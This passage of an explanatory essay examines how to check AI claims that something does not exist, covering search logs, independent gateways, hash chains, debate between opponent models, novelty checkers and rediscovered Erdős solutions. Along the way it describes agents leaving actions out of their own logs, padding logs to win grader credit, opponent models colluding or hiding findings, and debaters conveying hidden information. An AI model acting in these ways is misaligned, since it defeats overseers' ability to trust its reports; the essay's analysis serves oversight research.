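The list of places deals with the problem of choosing the right searches, as long as the list is right. Flynt's software drafts the list from a recorded run of an agent, and a person then corrects it. If the agent never searched the e-mail archive in that run, the draft will omit it, and unless the reviewer notices, later agents will get full marks for skipping it. Someone who knows a company well can probably write a good list of nine systems, but for the world's medical literature, the best anyone can do is a list of required sources.

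### Signatures and missing entries

Operators sometimes offer a signed log as proof that it is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a signature can't prove this. The paper first sets out what a claim about an agent has to specify before anyone looks at the records:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period;
3. the records that would settle the claim, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them;
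4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

A hospital could claim that in March its assistant searched all four registers required by version 3 of its search policy every time before answering that no trial existed. An auditor would check the claim against the assistant's log and the registers' own logs of incoming queries. One such answer without all four searches would contradict the claim. If a register had lost its log for a week and the remaining records showed no violation, the auditor would give the verdict "undecidable" and name the missing log.

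Zhao adds three conditions for agents. The evidence must rule out unrecorded actions, normally through a record that the agent doesn't write. A person's approval must cover the details of an action, such as an e-mail's recipient and attachment, and not just the decision to send it. The nearest equivalent in a search log is the exact query, since a reviewer needs more than "searched PubMed". Finally, an auditor must check separately that a log is complete and that nobody has altered it.

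The usual protection against alteration is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. If somebody edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match, and an outsider who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the change. But if the agent never records an action, the hashes still match. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log of three e-mails passes every check, even though the mail server recorded four.

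The general proof applies the earlier argument about unquoted trial reports to actions. If the agent leaves a forbidden action out of its log and no independent record covers it, an auditor sees the same records as if the agent had followed the policy, so she isn't entitled to call the claim supported. Zhao also cites a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into logs. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. Zhao's own examples are invented for teaching, and the method as a whole is still untested.

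A developer can apply this to searches by sending every query through a gateway that the agent can't control and that keeps its own log. The log would reveal the thirtieth query, which found the trial. The gateway would have to be the agent's only route to any source, and even then the log couldn't show whether the agent ignored a relevant document it received or answered from memory. The gateway also wouldn't help the agent choose better queries, though its log could show that the agent never tried the drug's brand name.

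### Ten minutes with a log

An assistant reports that there is no randomised trial of norvelast, an invented migraine drug with the brand name Calmira. It gives this log of searches from 1 October 2026.

| Line | Source | Query | Limits | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PubMed | norvelast | labelled as a randomised trial | 0 |
| 2 | PubMed | norvelast AND (randomised OR randomized) | English | 3 |
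| 3 | ClinicalTrials.gov | norvelast | none | 1 |
| 4 | Embase | norvelast AND (randomised OR randomized) | 2015 onwards | 7 |

The four searches returned eleven records, nine of them different. The assistant attaches all nine and gives a reason for rejecting each. A reviewer with ten minutes could spend them as follows:

1. **One minute on the form.** She checks that each line has a source, an exact query, its limits, a date and a count. This takes no expertise. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews by involving librarians and information specialists*, the protocol for a trial of peer review, uses four items from the PRISMA-S checklist that assessors can mark yes or no without judgement.
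2. **Two minutes on reruns.** She repeats lines 2 and 3. A count of four instead of three may only mean that the database has grown. A count of 40 would suggest that the log doesn't contain the query the database received.
3. **Four minutes on the rejected records.** She reads the nine reasons and opens the doubtful records, starting with the one from ClinicalTrials.gov. That register has a field for whether the investigators assigned patients at random. If they did, the assistant's claim is false however good its queries were.
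4. **One minute on gaps.** Line 1 relies on a label that a recent report may not have yet. Line 2 leaves out other languages, and line 4 leaves out everything before 2015. No line uses the brand name or NV-114, the code the manufacturer used before the drug had a name.
5. **Two minutes on a search of her own.** She enters "NV-114" in PubMed without any limits and finds a report of a randomised trial from 2011.

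Every line of the log was accurate, and a gateway's record would have matched it. The reviewer was able to refute the claim because she could see from the log which words the assistant hadn't tried. If the assistant had answered only "I searched three databases and found no randomised trials", she would have had to guess which words were missing, and might have used her ten minutes to repeat line 2.

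If her own search had also failed, she would have had somewhat more reason to believe the claim. How much more depends on how likely each search was to find a match if one existed, which the log doesn't record.

### Padding a log with easy queries

If graders prefer long logs, an assistant can add forty lines to this one in a few seconds. It could search PubMed for "norvelast RCT", "norvelast clinical trial" and "norvelast controlled study". It could also search for long exact phrases that no abstract is likely to contain, or search a chemistry database that holds no trials. Every line would be true, give the same result when rerun, and match the gateway's record. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because models often rephrase a failed query, and training that rewards the number of searches would encourage the habit.

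GroundEval's path score has a similar weakness if an agent can earn credit for opening each item on the list without reading it. This would lower the answer score when the thing being searched for exists, but when it doesn't, an agent that answers "no" would get full marks without having checked.

A reviewer can remove much of the padding by checking which lines could have found something the others couldn't. In a database that requires every word of a query to match, "norvelast RCT" can return only records that "norvelast" alone would return. One broad search therefore replaces any number of narrower versions of it, provided somebody reads its results. If a line returns nothing, the reviewer can delete its most restrictive word and search again. If even the drug's name returns nothing in a database that should cover it, the database may use another name, and the zeros in that part of the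 log are very weak evidence of absence.

The better reply is for the reviewer to rerun the search with her own terms, as in the last step above. Padding the log doesn't help against this, because the rerun's success depends on what she tries, not on how long the log is. Suppose the assistant has missed a trial that one in five of the queries she might reasonably try would find. If she picks at random from a large number of such queries, three will find the trial 49% of the time and ten will find it 89% of the time.

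She should choose the terms after the assistant has submitted its log, and she should not use the same list every time. A developer who knew that reviewers always try the brand name could train the assistant to include it and change nothing else. She should also take her terms from a source other than the log, such as a pharmacist's reference book or the manufacturer's early press releases, because reading forty lines that all contain "norvelast" makes it harder to think of "NV-114".

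The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and it drops to zero if none of her databases covers the journal. She could try a different index or write to the manufacturer, but that takes much longer than ten minutes. A reviewer on a fixed fee earns no more for finding the trial than for signing off the log.

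## Rewarding a second searcher for finding the missing item

A developer could instead reward a second AI system, the opponent, for proving the assistant wrong. If the assistant claims that no randomised trial of norvelast exists, the opponent earns a reward by producing one. If it finds the 2011 report on NV-114, it gives the rater one passage saying that the investigators assigned patients at random and another saying that NV-114 is norvelast. The rater then checks two quotations instead of judging a search, just as she would if the assistant had claimed that a trial exists.

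The method works because one item refutes an absence claim, even when no short piece of evidence can prove it. It also makes false claims riskier for the assistant. In the earlier example of training on raters' rewards, the developer needed a penalty above 2.75 points because raters found an existing trial only one time in five. With an opponent that finds an existing trial three times in four, any penalty is enough.

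The prize has to be for the item itself. If the opponent could also win by criticising the search, the rater would have to judge how serious each criticism was, which she is in no position to do. The opponent should also lose something when the rater rejects an item. Otherwise it could submit fifty near misses, such as trials of similar drugs, hoping that a tired rater accepts one.

### Debate with a single move

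In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Most questions would take several rounds, in which the models narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check. An absence claim needs only one move, because the opponent either produces an item or doesn't. More rounds are needed only if the models disagree about whether the item fits the description.

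The 2018 proposal assumed that an honest debater could compute for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption. In one of their protocols, the first model writes out every step of a computation, the second flags a step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has *T* steps, the debaters need time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

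For a register of 100,000 trial reports, the assistant would mark each one as a match or not. If it wrongly rejected report 61,304, the opponent would name that report and the judge would read it. A certificate of absence must still contain every record, as shown earlier. The judge can read just one report only because she relies on the opponent to have read the others.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, and only one of them survives when nobody has a complete list:

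- **A true claim wins against any opponent, however powerful or dishonest.** This still holds for the whole medical literature, because nobody can produce a trial that doesn't exist. The judge does have to recognise a forged or irrelevant one.
- **A false claim loses to an honest opponent.** This holds for the register, where the opponent can read every report. In the whole literature, the opponent may never come across the trial, so a false claim loses only as often as the opponent's search succeeds.

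In their example, a researcher asks a model to combine the existing studies on caffeine and learning, and the model's plan starts with a literature search. If the model excludes a study as flawed, the opposing model can object, and human raters decide whether the flaw is real. But the models can't argue about a study that neither of them has found.

The version of the theorem for uncertain judgements is less useful for absence claims. When raters may disagree about whether a report matches, the number of judgements needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how far the final answer can shift when opinions about individual steps shift slightly. For the claim "none of these *n* reports matches", *K* is about *n*. For example, if each of 1,000 reports becomes 0.001 percentage points more likely to count as a match, the chance that at least one does can rise by almost one percentage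 point. The protocol would therefore need more judgements than there are reports. The developer can avoid this by defining a match as the majority view of several raters, provided that no report splits them almost evenly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also envisage running the debate after training, without a human judge. Users would trust the first model's output unless the second model objected, so for an absence claim they would be relying on the second model not objecting.

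### What the opponent's silence is worth

If the opponent finds nothing, that is another failed search, and it lowers the odds that the item exists. How much it lowers them depends on the opponent's chance of finding items *that the assistant missed*, which can be far lower than its chance of finding items in general.

Suppose users ask 200 questions, and a trial exists for 100 of them. The assistant finds 80 of these trials, so it answers "none" 120 times and is wrong 20 times. The developer can choose between two opponents, each of which would find 80 of the 100 trials on its own.

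| Opponent | Finds, of the 20 missed trials | False "none" answers left |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | – | 20 of 120 (17%) |
| Different index, unrelated misses | 16 | 4 of 104 (4%) |
| Same index, similar queries | 2 | 18 of 118 (15%) |

The second opponent is nearly useless, although it looks as good as the first in a test on all 100 trials. A copy of the assistant would probably be like this, because it has the same training data and tends to choose the same words. A model from another vendor may still search the same index. The developer should give the opponent different sources as well as a different model, and tell the user what the assistant and the opponent each searched.

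### Opponents that don't try

Searching takes time and money, and most of the claims an opponent examines will be true. In the example, the better opponent finds a trial for 16 of 120 answers, so the prize has to be at least 7.5 times the cost of a search for the opponent to break even. If the assistant improved and missed only five trials, the same opponent would find four in 105 answers, and the prize would have to be about 26 times the cost. With a fixed prize, a better assistant can therefore lead its opponent to search less, and a user who hears nothing from the opponent can't tell whether it searched.

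The developer can measure how well the opponent searches by planting absence claims that she knows to be false and counting how many it refutes. The plants also give the opponent more chances to earn a reward, which makes searching more worthwhile. If she plants trials that the assistant found and has it deny them, the results will overstate the opponent's success rate. The second opponent in the table will find 78 out of 80 such trials, or about 98%, but it finds only 10% of the trials that the assistant really missed. Better plants are trials that the assistant missed and somebody found by another route, such as the records of an ethics committee.

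The opponent must not be able to recognise the plants either, or it could work hard on those and ignore the rest. Famous trials would be easy to spot, and so would questions that all arrive in one batch.

The two models might also cooperate. An opponent could find a trial and keep quiet about it, perhaps because its vendor also sells the assistant. A gateway that logs the opponent's queries and the documents it opens would reveal some of these cases. Or the assistant could deliberately make false claims for the opponent to refute, so that the pair can share the prizes. The pair gains only if the prize exceeds the assistant's penalty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the pair has nothing to share. However, their guarantee against false claims assumes an honest opponent and does not cover one that loses deliberately.

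An opponent that tries to win may still have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can often win while using its choice among acceptable statements to convey something else. In their model, small biases in a debater's probability estimates don't change the verdict, but the information they carry can add up over many rounds. A single-move debate gives the opponent fewer chances to do this, but it can still choose which item to show. If three trials refute the claim, an opponent that favours the drug could show only the most flattering one. The verdict that a trial exists would be correct, but the user might be misled about the drug. Asking the opponent for every trial it found would reduce the problem.

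### "No prior work does this"

Researchers make an absence claim whenever they call a result new. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports by scientists who used the model, includes a cautionary tale from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. They had wondered for years how large a certain kind of error-correcting code could be. GPT-5 proved half of the answer and they worked out the rest. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it named Alon's paper. They already knew of the paper when they asked, and one success proves little, but a model asked to find earlier work may find papers that it doesn't mention when asked for a proof.

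Several AI systems now do this job, though not all have a real opponent. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts up to three claimed contributions from a paper and sends 6 to 12 queries to an academic search engine. In the paper's example, the queries returned 2,328 results, which filters reduced to 73 papers. The system compares each contribution with the full text of up to ten candidates. To report that an earlier paper refutes a contribution, it must quote both papers, and software checks the quotations. If the check fails, the system changes its verdict to "cannot refute".

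That rule protects authors from invented accusations, but it also means that the label "cannot refute" covers unrelated papers, partial overlaps and real refutations whose quotations failed the check. The system also can't recover a paper that the filters removed. Zhang and colleagues ran it on more than 500 conference submissions, but they had not yet measured its error rates.

*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) assigns four roles to language models. A prosecutor argues that a paper overlaps with earlier work, a defender argues that it differs, a judge scores it from 1 to 5, and a critic can ask the judge to reconsider once. But the prosecutor receives only the papers that the system has already retrieved from a fixed collection. It doesn't do a second search, so it can't produce a relevant paper that the retrieval step missed.

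Tian and Liang tested the scores on 50 papers, ten at each level of novelty, but did not measure how often the system finds a known earlier paper. With four roles instead of one, the average error fell from 1.48 to 1.26 points using Gemini and from 1.22 to 1.16 using Qwen3. The prompts also differed, so the roles may not be the cause. Giving every paper a 3 would have produced an average error of 1.20, lower than three of the four results.

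The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) comes closer to a real opponent, because it is told to assume that the central claim is already known and to look for proof of that. It searches several sources, follows citations, and labels each claim open, partly known, known, or equivalent to something known. If it finds the claim in earlier work, the system has to change the claimed contribution or show how it goes beyond the earlier result. In an optional mode, models from three vendors review the work separately and then criticise one another's reviews, which may reduce shared blind spots. The agent is told to be sceptical but is not rewarded for finding earlier work, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that a stronger evaluation is still to come.

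### Detection rates with planted papers

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, did measure detection, using planted items. A language model rewrote each of 95 recent papers as four increasingly disguised research proposals, making 380 in total. Each novelty checker received a proposal and a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. Liu and colleagues then removed the original and ran the test again. They also tested 400 model-generated ideas that seemed absent from the earlier literature but that researchers later realised at least in part.

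The table shows six of the checkers. The first row is a retrieval filter by Si and colleagues. AI Scientist, CoI-Agent and ResearchAgent generate research ideas. ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own checker, which compares proposals with earlier work claim by claim. The OpenNovelty-style checker is their simplified imitation of the deployed OpenNovelty system.

| Checker | Rejected with the original in the pool | Rejected with the original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
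|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 99.7% | 10% | 11.5% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The middle column shows why the prize should depend on producing the item. The filter by Si and colleagues detects every copy, but it rejects almost as many proposals when there is nothing to find. A rater who saw only whether it had rejected a proposal would learn very little. If the filter had to quote the earlier paper each time it rejected a proposal, she could dismiss most of the false alarms.

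The detection rates apply only when the right paper is already in a small pool. If a search of the open literature retrieved that paper 60% of the time, a checker that recognised it 97% of the time would detect 58% of copies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed pools provide little evidence about retrieval. The last column also depends on an absence claim, because a language model decided that an idea was new by comparing it with the eight closest papers in a pool that typically held 174.

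A single unoriginal contribution is much harder to detect than a copied paper, and most papers are not copies. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that already contained one of the claimed contributions. For each submission, they put the earlier paper in a pool with 19 others. ClaimNov ranked it first for only 21% of the submissions. Choosing the paper whose text was most similar to the whole proposal did better, at 37%. They suggest using a checker like ClaimNov as a reward when training AI systems to do research. A system trained that way could learn to reuse contributions that the checker tends to miss.

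### Does a failed refutation count for nothing?

The designers of these systems agree that failing to find earlier work doesn't establish novelty. Zhang and colleagues say this about a result of "cannot refute", and Tian and Liang instruct their scoring models not to treat a missing refutation or sparse search results as sufficient evidence that a paper is new. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave the final judgement to people.

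The rule is sensible as a ban on announcing "this is new". It would be too strict if it also meant ignoring failed searches, because a search that could have found earlier work but didn't is some evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that earlier work exists. If a checker would detect a copied paper 97% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance of a copy to about 3%. If it would detect a single unoriginal contribution 21% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance that the contribution is unoriginal only to 44%. So the strict rule discards little evidence about single contributions at present, but it would discard strong evidence about copies if retrieval were reliable.

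Zhang and colleagues also warn that authors could use vague terms to make earlier work harder to retrieve. Authors would benefit from doing this if the second searcher's failure to find anything counted in their favour. A developer could limit the damage by separately measuring how often searchers find existing work when claims are vaguely worded, and giving a failed search less weight for those claims.

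### The Erdős problems website

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to collect them and label each one as open or solved. Bloom explained on X in October 2025 that "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper that solved the problem, though a reader might take it to mean that nobody had solved it.

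He was responding to claims about what GPT-5 had achieved. That month, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had used it to search for published solutions to problems on the site. According to their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, they gave the model a link to a problem or a screenshot of it and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. It found the solution to the first, problem 339, on the first attempt. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed that problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many for a person to check quickly. The searches found published solutions to ten problems and partial results on 11 more. Some people thought GPT-5 had solved the problems itself, which Bloom called "a dramatic misrepresentation".

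The solutions had been hard to find. A 1984 paper settled problem 515 by proving a more general theorem in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. Christian Pommerenke solved problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. A published review of the 1961 paper didn't mention the solution. Once GPT-5 had pointed to these papers, the mathematicians could check them. They found no invented references, though the model sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

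This process began before AI was used. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these changes reflected the rediscovery of old solutions. The October searches still left old solutions to find. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system in December 2025 on the 700 problems still marked open. This yielded 13 correct and meaningful answers, eight of them to problems that already had published solutions. The system found the published solution for five of the eight. For the other three, it produced its own proof, and human auditors later found an earlier one.

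Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts checked the literature. The literature search took them longer than any other step, including checking whether the proofs were correct. They warn that they may have missed earlier solutions even for the remaining five. One of the three rediscovered answers had appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

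These checks worked much like rewarding an opponent, except that the reward was credit among mathematicians rather than cash. Announcing a new solution gives other people a reason to look for an old one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) draws on a community list of AI work on the problems. For 24 problems on that list, people identified comparable literature only after an AI system had produced its result. One was problem 281. An AI system found an elegant proof, and soon afterwards a user of the site noticed that an obscure theorem by Rogers reduced the problem to a result that Davenport and Erdős had published in 1936. Rogers's theorem is apparently not available online. That may be why AI tools missed it, and two AI opponents with different indexes could both have missed it too.

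Bloom, Terence Tao and others have also begun to report on the site when GPT-5 and other models search for a solution to a problem and find none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a report a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely. The site could make these reports more informative by testing the same models on problems whose obscure solutions are already known.

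Developers now use "open" problems to test AI systems, but a problem wrongly labelled open can test literature search instead of mathematical ability. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, dropped one candidate after a second review found its answer in the literature. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. Mathematicians have probably searched harder for solutions to these problems than to obscure ones, so their "open" labels should be more reliable.
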